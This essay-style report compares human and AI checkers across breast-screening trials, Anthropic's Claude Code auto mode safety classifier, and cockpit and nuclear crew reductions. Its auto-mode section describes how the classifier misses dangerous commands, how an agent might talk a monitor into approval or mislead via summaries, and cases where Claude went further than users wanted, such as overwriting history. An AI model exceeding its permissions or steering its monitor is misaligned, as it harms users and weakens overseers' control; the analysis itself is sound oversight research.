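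The interval cancer rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the trial passed its main test because the upper limit of the interval was below 1.20. Two more interval cancers among the 53,043 women in the AI group would have raised that limit to about 1.21, and the trial would have failed.

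The best estimate is 12% fewer interval cancers with AI-supported screening, so passing the test narrowly doesn't mean it was nearly worse. It passed narrowly because interval cancers are rare, and even a trial of this size recorded only 175. If both groups had recorded 93, the upper limit would have been about 1.33 and the test would have failed, even though the groups had identical results.

Lång and colleagues say they chose the 20% margin by weighing interval cancers against the readings saved. That margin would have allowed about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women at the standard group's rate.

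A 20% limit on the increase in interval cancers is looser than it sounds, because many of these cancers aren't the radiologists' mistakes. Some tumours grow after the screening, and others don't show up on the image. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20% to 30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. If removing a checker increased only the misses in that group, they could rise by two-thirds, or even double, before total interval cancers rose by 20%. The trial gives no sign that this happened, but a company that copies the method should separately count the failures a checker could have prevented.

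The gain in sensitivity may also overstate the benefit to patients. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other 65 might have surfaced more than two years later, and finding those early could have helped. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Lång and colleagues raised this worry at the interim stage, when the AI group had 60 in situ cancers (ones that have not spread into nearby tissue) against 38 in the standard group. In the full results, though, sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for in situ ones. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89.

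The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and its full results appeared in January 2026. Software companies may replace an AI reviewer several times in that time. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the mammograms so that researchers could run newer versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with the known outcomes. The payments company could do the same with old code changes whose faults it has since discovered. Reusing old cases tests the AI's judgement, but not how people will respond to a new version's advice.

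The remaining human readers were well qualified. Sixteen radiologists at one unit did all the reading, and only those with more than two years' experience could read alone. Jessie Gommers, the final paper's first author, said the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals, because at least one radiologist still reads every mammogram.

### A study that put AI in the second reader's place

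In MASAI, each mammogram went through only one of the two chains, so nobody could count the cancers that the missing radiologist would have caught. At a hospital in Stockholm, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues had two radiologists and an AI system all examine the same mammograms from 55,581 women, without seeing each other's verdicts (*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, 2023). If any of the three flagged a mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman.

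| Whose flags count | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 |
| First radiologist and AI | 261 |
| AI alone | 246 |
| Both radiologists and AI | 269 |

The two radiologists and the AI together found 269 cancers. The first radiologist and the AI found 261 of these, so only the second radiologist flagged the remaining eight. The AI alone flagged 19 others. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI therefore loses eight cancers and gains 19, raising the total from 250 to 261.

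A hospital that already used both radiologists and the AI would only lose detections by dropping a radiologist. Without the second radiologist, it would miss eight more cancers, or 3% of those that anyone found. Dropping the first as well would make it miss another 15. Both figures are upper limits on marginal catch, because the study couldn't count the cancers that all three missed.

Using the AI also meant more cases to discuss. One radiologist and the AI together flagged 4,972 women, 21% more than two radiologists did. The discussion removed most of the false alarms, and the number of women recalled fell by 4%. So the hospital could save one reading of every mammogram only because people still judged the flagged ones.

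Dembrower and colleagues accepted at most a 15% relative drop in cancers found. They took the figure from earlier research, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. This gives the margin a more concrete basis than most, because patients already face that much variation depending on who reads their images.

Like a shadow run, the study can't show how the first radiologist would work without a colleague. It also can't be used to compare interval cancers between chains, because every woman went through all three checks. The radiologists in the discussion knew who had flagged each image, and Dembrower and colleagues suspect that those radiologists were too quick to dismiss cases that only the AI had flagged, which would make the AI look worse than it was.

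Setting the AI's threshold was also difficult. The researchers had used old mammograms to choose a threshold that should have raised detection by 2%, but the actual rise was higher. They suggest that hospitals may have to recalibrate such systems repeatedly during use.

### Results from other screening programmes

Results elsewhere have mostly been favourable. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark's national programme, AI cut the reading workload by 33.5% while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither programme assigned women at random, so other differences could account for part of the gain.

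Combining the studies doesn't help much. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools MASAI, the Stockholm study and a Korean one to get a detection ratio of 1.13 (confidence interval 0.83 to 1.55). The review advises against using this figure because the studies addressed different questions. In the Korean programme, one radiologist reads each mammogram, so AI was added as an aid and didn't replace anyone.

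Which person the AI replaces can also matter. In the screening data behind *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced than the first and detected more cancers, so the researchers expected a lower detection rate when the AI replaced the second reader. The payments company faces the same choice between its two engineers. Disagreements also take time to resolve. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated AI as one of two readers for 275,900 cases. Human workload fell by 30% to 45%, but the share of cases that needed a further decision rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

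England began a much larger trial, called EDITH, in November 2026. It will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial will compare AI as the second reader, AI that sorts mammograms by risk, and current double reading, according to its ISRCTN registry entry, *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. This should help to separate two uses of AI that the Swedish studies tested at different hospitals. At least one radiologist will still read every image, according to 张's report for the news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026). The health service will change its practice only if the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective as the current method.

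### Replacing approvals in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That rate alone proves little, because most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object when the question seems worth their time.

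Many users had already set Claude Code to skip some or all permission prompts. Nearly half of those who ran it from the command line had written rules that let at least some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of those rules were broad enough to let almost anything run. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

Auto mode hands the approvals to a classifier, a language model that decides whether an action may go ahead. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, edits within the project folder and actions that only read files normally go ahead without the classifier's approval. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands and anything that reaches outside the project.

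The classifier sees what the user asked for and what the agent is about to do, but not the agent's explanation of why the action is safe. Anthropic removed these explanations so that the agent couldn't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The payments company could do the same for its AI reviewer if it fears that a misleading summary could get past both of its remaining checkers.

To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers did coding work in a workspace built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. At one point in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic then checked whether the classifier would have blocked the same command.

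The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Only the classifier stopped the command in 800 cases, and only the tester did in six. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

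Of 1,053 dangerous commands, 110 get past the chain with both checkers, 116 without the person and 910 without the classifier. The person's marginal catch is therefore 0.6% of the commands, and the classifier's is 76%. Allowing for chance, the person's marginal catch is unlikely to exceed about 1.2% if the commands are independent.

If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a person who answers every request will stop about one extra dangerous command per 175,000 requests. At five seconds per request, that takes about 240 hours. As with code review, whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage the command would do.

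### Why the coincident-miss ratio looks reassuring

If people and the classifier missed commands independently, they would miss about 100 of the 1,053 in common. They missed 110 in common, so the coincident-miss ratio is 1.10. A ratio of 1 means independence, so the two checkers' misses might appear almost unrelated.

But the ratio could not have been much higher here. People missed 86% of the commands, so they would have missed most of the 116 that the classifier let through even if the two shared no blind spots. If they had approved all 116, the ratio would have been only 1.16. The observed ratio is about 60% of the way from the value for independence to the value for complete overlap.

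People stopped 13.6% of all the commands but only 5.2% of those the classifier had missed. They caught six of the missed commands, and would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the classifier's. On the THERP scale from nuclear safety, this falls between high and complete dependence.

The shared misses may partly reflect a few difficult commands. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the test used. If there were only a dozen, most of the 116 misses could come from one or two that the classifier never flagged as dangerous, and the 5.2% would mainly measure how people respond to those commands.

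### What the experiment left out

Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if people can leave it running for hours, so the company had an interest in the result. Anthropic published enough numbers for others to rebuild the table, but it designed the test, chose the commands and ran the classifier on them itself.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is so wide that neither effect is likely to reverse it, but the number of extra catches could easily have been twenty instead of six.

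The choice of commands is a more serious problem. Anthropic used clearly dangerous ones, but in real use, whether a command is harmful often depends on what the user meant. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than an Anthropic employee wanted, the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could be roughly 9% to 30%. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company, an example of planted faults being easier to catch than real ones.

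In most of the real misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a pull request hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the pull request's history. A person should have the biggest advantage over the classifier in these cases, because the user knows what they meant and the classifier has to infer it. A test built on clearly dangerous commands would contain few such cases.

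The 52 cases can't establish how large the advantage is. They came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so people had caught some of them by definition. A fair comparison would show ambiguous commands to the person who wrote the original request.

The experiment also tested people on the kind of task they do worst. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe, and it weakens the case for keeping the existing prompts as much as the case for removing people altogether. The experiment did not test how well people do when they see only five requests a day.

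Which five the person saw would matter. If they saw only actions the classifier had blocked, they could release the harmless ones but couldn't prevent any of the 116 escapes. To prevent those, they would have to see actions the classifier had allowed. A company could send a person a random sample of these, plus every action that touches customers' money.

The table also leaves out false alarms. Every command in it was dangerous, so a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic's earlier tests also measured false alarms, using 10,000 real actions by its employees. The classifier first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders anything it flagged. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the 52 real cases. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. The second stage could only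 release actions that the first had blocked, so it couldn't catch anything the first had missed.

### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared sessions in which people approved commands with sessions in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners allowed this. A model graded how much harm the agent had done and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

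This comparison involves real work, unlike the experiment, but its percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Suppose the safety systems flag 1,000 of 100,000 manual sessions and 4,000 of 100,000 auto mode sessions. At Anthropic's rates, 63 of the flagged manual sessions and 96 of the flagged auto mode sessions would contain serious harm. Auto mode would have the lower percentage but more seriously harmful sessions overall. A proper comparison would also need the share of all sessions flagged in each mode.

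Users also chose their own mode, so people in auto mode may have had different tasks or more experience. Some manual-approval sessions may have included commands that nobody approved, because many users had written broad rules. If the model that graded the sessions misses the same kinds of harm as the classifier, it would overlook harm mainly in auto mode. These problems don't all bias the comparison in the same direction. The 6.3% and 2.4% figures are consistent with the experiment but are weak evidence on their own.

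Outside testers evaluated deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British AI safety firm, found weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate evaluation by Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts against each of three Claude models succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks switched off, so the auto mode result mostly reflects the models themselves and is weak evidence of how much the classifier adds.

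### From preview to default

Auto mode started as a cautious alternative to having no checks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for Team plan customers and advised using it in isolated environments. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes it as much better than skipping permission checks, but arguably worse than carefully approving every action. It also warns that the classifier can't simply replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

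By August 2026, Anthropic was comparing auto mode with the average user, who approves nearly everything. It made auto mode the default from 14 August for new Claude Code sessions on three plans for individuals and teams, unless users or their administrators had chosen another setting. The new comparison is reasonable because the default removes the average user's approvals. But a team that reads every command carefully has more to lose, and Anthropic's figures don't measure how much.

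If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. This fallback helps when the agent keeps attempting something risky, but not when the classifier allows a dangerous action, because allowed actions don't count towards either limit. Anthropic didn't report how well people judge the requests that reach them this way. They might do better than the testers, because they have been interrupted less and have a clear sign of trouble, or worse, because they haven't been following the session.

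In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same plans. It said it had used its findings from Claude Code to strengthen auto mode across its products, but the published data cover only Claude Code. Users' requests and the possible harmful actions may differ in other apps. The standard for expiring evidence calls for new tests when the kind of work changes.

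Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. Auto mode also replaces only the approval of individual actions. The classifier judges whether a command is safe to run and isn't meant to catch a wrong refund rule. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro use auto mode, and their engineers still review the finished pull requests. On this evidence, the payments company could stop asking its engineers to approve the agent's commands, at least outside its live systems, but it would learn almost nothing about whether it can remove the second sign-off.

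## Precedents for smaller crews in cockpits and control rooms

People in aviation and nuclear power were debating smaller crews long before AI reviewers existed. In both industries, someone had to show that a machine or another person could take over a crew member's work. Airliners no longer carry a flight engineer, who managed the engines, fuel and other systems from a separate panel. Aircraft makers now want to let one of the two remaining pilots sleep during the cruise. US regulators created a new control-room post at nuclear plants after the Three Mile Island accident and later agreed that one company's reactors could operate without it.

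### How airliners lost the flight engineer

From 1948, US rules required a flight engineer on any transport aircraft certified to take off at more than 80,000 pounds. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test, which required manufacturers to show that their proposed crew could safely fly, navigate, communicate, avoid other aircraft and run the systems. The FAA approved the DC-9 for two pilots that year, and the two-pilot Boeing 737 followed in 1967. Pilots resisted, and several airlines flew the 737 with three-person cockpit crews for years.

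The dispute peaked in 1980, when the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a new version of the DC-9, for two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a pilots' union, objected, and President Reagan appointed a task force of three to review the decision. Its members were John McLucas, a former Secretary of the Air Force; Fred Drinkwater, who ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre; and Howard Leaf, the Air Force's inspector general. None of them worked for an airline, an aircraft maker or a union, though McLucas had once headed the FAA. They had 120 days, held ten days of hearings and borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force.

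In the *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) agreed that two pilots could fly the DC-9-80 safely and that safety did not justify adding a third person. They were more cautious about three aircraft still in development, the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310, which they thought two pilots could "potentially" fly safely.

### What the third person did

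ALPA and the flight engineers' union said the third crew member did much more than run the engineer's panel. They said this person took on some of the pilots' work when they were busy, watched for other aircraft and pointed out the pilots' mistakes. The third crew member also dealt with the cabin and the airline so that the pilots could concentrate, and could help if a pilot fell ill.

Manufacturers responded mainly by reducing the panel work until two people could do it. On the original DC-9, Douglas put all the flight controls within reach of either pilot and simplified other systems. The FAA counted ten further changes on the DC-9-80 that reduced workload compared with the previous version, and nine of them removed a task.

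Simplifying an aircraft's systems does not replace a third crew member's help in catching a pilot's mistakes or spotting light aircraft, so McLucas and colleagues addressed those functions separately. They wanted cabin crew to handle passengers' problems without the pilots, and airlines to train pilots to recognise a colleague's incapacitation. They also supported electronic collision-warning systems, which the FAA expected to be three or four years from production. They did not make the two-pilot crew wait for these systems, because they judged that the third person's limited view added little.

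The evidence on workload came mainly from test flights. Douglas and the FAA operated the DC-9-80 as a small airline would. The same pilots flew three days in a row through busy airspace while testers simulated equipment failures and a pilot's incapacitation. Everyone on the evaluation team thought two pilots were enough.

ALPA replied that the pilots on these flights were test pilots, not ordinary airline pilots, and that the daily logs recorded numerous errors even though the workload was never high. Its members also doubted the main workload measure, which timed each pilot's physical tasks. Douglas conceded that the measure left out mental effort. McLucas and colleagues accepted some of the criticism but found that no better method was ready for use.

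The union's most important request was for crews of two and crews of three to fly the same realistic scenarios in a simulator. The FAA said it had no power to make a manufacturer test an alternative crew. McLucas and colleagues rejected the idea because they thought it very unlikely that any practical experiment could separate the effect of crew size on performance from the effects of training, experience, personality and cockpit design.

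They may have been right about the experiments available in 1981, but an effect too small to detect in a few dozen crews could still matter over millions of flights.

### What the accident records could show

Because there was no experiment, the two sides argued over accident statistics. McLucas and colleagues compiled their own figures for US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. They counted 74 of 230 accidents as crew-related, meaning that investigators had named a pilot or flight engineer as a cause or factor.

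| Accident rate | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

The task force found only the top row's difference statistically significant, and most of that difference came from turbulence injuries on the Boeing 747. In the bottom row, two-person crews do worse. The rates imply that their flights averaged under an hour, while three-person crews' flights averaged nearly two. Counting by departure instead of by hour therefore favours two-person crews. McLucas and colleagues reasonably preferred to count by departure because most accidents happen near airports.

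Even the per-departure figures can't show whether two-person crews were as safe as three-person crews. They imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three-person crews. With numbers that small, the true rate for two-person crews could have been anywhere from about half the rate for three-person crews to nearly 40% above it. McLucas and colleagues found the two safety records statistically indistinguishable and, from that, judged two-person crews "at least as safe". A non-inferiority test would have supported that judgment only if regulators were willing to accept a 40% increase in the accident rate.

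The comparison also mixed crew size with other differences between the aircraft. ALPA complained that the three-person group included wide-body jets, which had more accidents, but it then put propeller aircraft with a worse record into the two-person group. The FAA's study had found a significantly lower accident rate for two-person crews. When the task force applied the FAA's exclusion rules consistently, it excluded 50 more accidents, and the two-person rate became slightly, but not significantly, higher than the three-person rate.

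The 737 offered a fairer comparison because some airlines flew it with two people and others with three, but there was too little data. In five years of rule violations, the task force could identify only five by two-person 737 crews and three by three-person ones.

Its experts then read the files on the 74 crew-related accidents to learn whether another person would have helped. The investigators had described in detail what happened, but none had considered crew size as even an indirect cause.

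Reports of less serious events gave the union some support. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. In near-collisions that three-person crews noticed in time to take evasive action, the third person saw the other aircraft first in 37% of cases. McLucas and colleagues gave this evidence little weight because the reports were voluntary and they often had to infer the crew's size. The 37% also doesn't measure how often the pilots would have missed the other aircraft without a third person, since one of them might have seen it a moment later.

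Some of the evidence against having a third crew member was also weak. In a study of approach and landing accidents, twelve involved three-person crews, and the third member had warned the pilot about a deviation in only two of them. Because the study covered only accidents, it left out every flight on which a warning had prevented one.

The best support for the decision was the two-pilot jets' own safety record. By 1981, they had made more than 19 million departures in the United States, and McLucas and colleagues could see that they were not crashing at an alarming rate. That record is good evidence that two pilots were enough, but much weaker evidence that the third crew member had added nothing.

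### One pilot awake during the cruise

Manufacturers have since proposed extended minimum-crew operations. Two pilots would still take off and land together, but during the cruise one could leave the cockpit for up to two and a half hours and sleep for much of that time. This would let airlines fly long routes with fewer pilots. European rules already allow one pilot to take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes while the other flies.

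The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on whether flying with one pilot on duty would be as safe as flying with two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Zon and Roelen, 2025) summarizes the results. The researchers first described how two pilots handle 25 situations, such as an engine failure, a fuel leak or a call from air traffic control. They then worked through each situation with a single pilot and asked what would have to make up for the missing one. They also interviewed manufacturers, surveyed pilots and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators.

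The method identifies functions that a workload study could miss. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, for example, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. A colleague in the cockpit would already be awake, but Zon and Roelen doubt that the sleeping pilot could wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time.

### Noticing that a pilot is unwell

Two pilots watch each other, often without meaning to. One may notice that the other is sweating, has gone quiet or is making odd inputs, and can ask about it. A system that replaces the second pilot also has to notice such signs and follow up on them.

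The benchmark for detection is a 1971 experiment by Harper and colleagues, in which pilots simulated subtle incapacitation. Their fellow crew members took an average of 90 seconds to notice, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. Zon and Roelen want an automatic system to perform similarly. A single simulation from more than fifty years ago is a weak basis for a safety standard, but it gives manufacturers a number to meet.

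*Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) reviews the available sensors and finds none that can detect every kind of incapacitation. Movement disturbs heart-rate monitors, and sunglasses or changing light can confuse eye trackers. A sensitive system raises many false alarms, while a less sensitive one may respond only after the pilot has been asleep for several minutes. Boeing already has a system that raises an alert when a pilot hasn't touched certain controls for a set time, but pilots often don't need to touch them during a long cruise.

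Serious medical emergencies are rare, at fewer than one per million flight hours, but milder problems are far more common. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) draws on a project survey with 6,300 usable responses, in which pilots reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours. The survey didn't define the term, and many respondents counted fatigue. Pilots also chose whether to respond, and some received the survey from their unions, so the true rate could be quite different. But if the reported rate is even roughly right, the second pilot's usual contribution is to notice that a colleague is tired or distracted.

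Flying alone may also make fatigue worse. Zon and Roelen report that in the A320 experiment by Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (*Ancillary Report on Task 4*), 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot. Several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Cabin crew could look in every 15 minutes, but that interval is far longer than 90 seconds, and many cargo flights have no cabin crew.

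Roelen and van Droogenbroeck cite US records from 1980 to 1989 in which a pilot became incapacitated 51 times on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases and 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. These figures probably exaggerate the contrast because they come from accident data, which may omit lone pilots who fainted briefly and recovered. Still, the airline record is strong evidence that the second pilot works as a backup.

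### Checking each other's decisions

A pilot flying alone has nobody to check their work in many situations, such as setting a new heading, working through a failure or picking an airport to divert to. Zon and Roelen think software could check some predictable tasks, but they found no technology or procedure that replaces cross-checking in general. Pilots could check their own work, but they risk repeating their own mistakes.

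In the A350 experiment, Niedermeier and Buch (2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*) had nine crews handle a passenger's worsening illness and a double hydraulic failure. The captain left the simulator to "rest", and the other pilot flew alone until calling the captain back.

One pilot chose to divert to a closed airport and noticed the mistake only while explaining the decision to the returning captain, so the captain helped just by being someone to explain it to. Another accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure, and realised because a second warning sounded. Three of the nine lone pilots rated their mental workload after the hydraulic failure at or near the top of the scale.

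Bringing the captain back didn't solve everything. Three crews left out the engines' reverse thrust when they calculated how much runway they needed. They ended up flying about an hour further to London, despite the aircraft's instruction to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch couldn't tell whether this was a mistake or deliberate caution.

Returning captains were also supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, because people think poorly just after waking. This effect, called sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. In each scenario, more than half the captains started helping early. Several said a fixed wait was unrealistic in an emergency, especially for the person legally responsible for the flight.

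Nine crews are too few for statistical conclusions, and none flew these scenarios with both pilots present throughout. A normal crew might also have picked the closed airport. An earlier simulator study by NASA and the FAA compared pilots flying alone with two-pilot crews. The lone pilots coped with every failure they faced, but they reported a higher workload and rated the flights as less safe than the two-pilot crews did.

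### "Not demonstrated" and "not safe"

Zon and Roelen conclude that nobody can currently demonstrate that one pilot in the cruise is as safe as two. This doesn't show that one pilot is more dangerous, and some of their results support the manufacturers' position. In the A320 experiment, the lone pilots' workload stayed comfortable. Crews also handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting, although the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire started.

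The manufacturers could have made a stronger case by explaining how their new systems would work. They told the researchers only that the new aircraft would monitor pilots and help them brief each other. Zon and Roelen therefore couldn't estimate how well the systems would perform, and gave no credit for them. The systems might be excellent, but a regulator can't approve a replacement based only on a description.

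EASA accepted the conclusion, but only for current cockpits. Its rulemaking now focuses on new cockpit technology for two-pilot flights, including systems that monitor alertness and reduce workload. If the technology works well on those flights, EASA may reconsider smaller crews. With two pilots still on board, airlines could compare the sensors with a human colleague on thousands of ordinary flights before relying on them, much as the payments company could shadow-run an AI reviewer.

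Other safety rules may also depend on the second pilot. In *Aeromedical Concerns About Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors would need a new way of assessing medical risk, because the present approach treats the second pilot as a main safeguard. Ries Simons also worked on the incapacitation study for EASA, so the paper doesn't independently confirm that study's findings. The argument holds without them, though, because a pilot with a slightly raised risk of fainting is much less dangerous when someone else can land the plane.

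### The engineer in the nuclear control room

During the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission responded by requiring a shift technical advisor, someone with engineering training who would work out what was happening while others operated the controls. In 1985 it allowed plants to give this role to a suitably qualified senior operator, so they could keep the engineering knowledge on shift without the extra person.

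In 2021 the US nuclear regulator accepted a plan from NuScale, a company that designs small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to twelve reactors from one control room, with no shift technical advisor. NuScale argued that its reactors would shut down and cool themselves in the accidents they were designed for, without an operator or outside power. It also tested crews on demanding events in a simulator.

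The advisor was there to keep a bad decision from damaging the reactor, and NuScale argued that with its design far fewer decisions could do so. That differs from replacing a person with a sensor that watches a pilot. The weakness of the argument is that it depends on the design working as intended. No NuScale plant was operating in 2021, so the regulator had analysis and simulator results but no record of real shifts.

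### Who had to prove what

| Post | What the person contributed | Proposed replacement | Who had to make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight engineer | Running systems, spotting traffic, catching pilots' errors | Simpler systems, plus changes to procedures and training | The manufacturer, to show that two were enough; in practice the union, to show that three were better |
| Second pilot during the cruise | Cross-checking, noticing incapacitation, sharing work | Sensors and more automation, with no general substitute for cross-checking | The manufacturers, to show that one was as safe as two |
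| Shift technical advisor | A detached engineering view in an emergency | A reactor that relies less on operators' decisions | NuScale, to show that its crew could run the plant |

The standard of proof probably affected these decisions as much as the evidence did. The 1981 task force asked whether two pilots were enough, which could be shown with a long record of safe flights. The European researchers asked whether one pilot was as safe as two, function by function. The flight engineer might have lasted longer under the European standard, because nobody had shown that anything fully replaced a third person keeping watch or giving warnings. The proposal to let one pilot sleep would have had a better chance under the 1981 standard, though the lack of reliable incapacitation detection would still have been a serious obstacle.

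Both questions are legitimate. Asking whether the smaller crew is enough makes sense when there is an agreed level of acceptable risk and a large record to compare with it. Otherwise, "enough" tends to mean whatever the people proposing the cut are comfortable with. The payments company has no agreed limit on serious escapes and only 1,000 releases a year, so it should ask the European question about its second engineer.

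European rules also permit a single pilot on some small commercial aircraft with nine or fewer passenger seats. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck explain that this is partly because a crash could kill fewer people.

### How far the comparison with AI reviewers goes

The cockpit cases are a good guide to how a company should describe a checker's job before removing it. A description that lists only the official task of approving releases will leave out informal work, such as asking an awkward question or noticing that the first engineer is exhausted. Working through 25 realistic situations, as the European researchers did, would reveal more than a job description. The company's incident reviews should also ask whether another reviewer would probably have caught the fault. Accident investigators hadn't asked that about flight engineers, and by 1981 it was too late to find out from their files.

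The sleeping pilot also resembles an engineer who no longer does routine review but stays on call. When called, the engineer will need time to understand what the agent has been doing, and in an emergency may start making decisions before understanding it. An up-to-date summary would help, provided the agent whose work is in doubt doesn't write it.

The automation itself is less comparable. The DC-9-80's new systems removed crew tasks, and engineers could specify and test what each system should do. A faster coding agent may give reviewers more to read, so the history of the flight engineer offers little support for the idea that reviewers become unnecessary as agents do more.

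A software company can usually hold a release until someone has looked at it, and can often reverse it afterwards, whereas a pilot who is unsure can't stop the aircraft in mid-air. The company therefore doesn't always need a replacement that reacts within 90 seconds.

An AI oversight chain is also much easier to test than a flight crew. No two flights are the same, and a simulator session takes up a whole crew, but a software company can run the same planted flaws through its chain with and without the checker. That is close to the comparison that ALPA asked for and the 1981 task force considered impractical.

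## Whether a series of small cuts hides a large risk

So far the payments company has treated removing its second engineer as a single decision. It may be the latest of three removals, if the company has already removed a tester and a third engineer, each after a test found little harm. Each decision could have been reasonable, yet the three together might add more risk than the company would have accepted in one step.

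A series of small cuts can hide a large risk in four ways. The increases in risk allowed for each cut can multiply, checkers can cover for each other, people can mistake a quiet period for proof of safety, and each increase in risk can be too small to detect. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others.

### Margins that multiply

A company might let each removal raise escapes by up to 20%, compared with the chain just before it. If it starts with 100 escapes a year, it could have 120 after one removal, 144 after two, 173 after three and 207 after four. Each removal stays within the limit, but together they more than double the number of escapes. To keep the total increase to 20% over four removals, the company would have to limit each one to about 4.7%.

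A strict test makes the worst case very unlikely. In a non-inferiority test with the usual settings, a removal that actually raises escapes by 20% has only a 2.5% chance of passing, so four such removals would all pass about once in 2.5 million attempts. But if the company accepts any removal whose measured increase is below 20%, each of these removals passes about half the time, and all four pass about one time in 16.

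Smaller increases pass a strict test more easily, and they multiply too. Four removals that each add 10% raise escapes by 46%.

### Biocreep in drug trials

Medical researchers call a similar problem biocreep. When a good treatment already exists, it may be unethical to give patients a placebo, so researchers check that a new drug isn't much worse than the existing one. If each new drug is slightly worse than the last, a later one may do little or nothing for patients, even though every drug passed its trial.

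According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, regulators typically aim for a new drug to keep at least half of the older drug's effect. If four successive drugs each kept exactly half of the previous one's effect, the fourth would have about 6% of the original drug's benefit.

Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated how often this would happen. Each series began with an effective drug that beat a placebo, followed by ten trials that each compared a new drug with an approved one. A new drug passed if the results showed, with the usual confidence, that it kept at least half of the older drug's effect. They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions.

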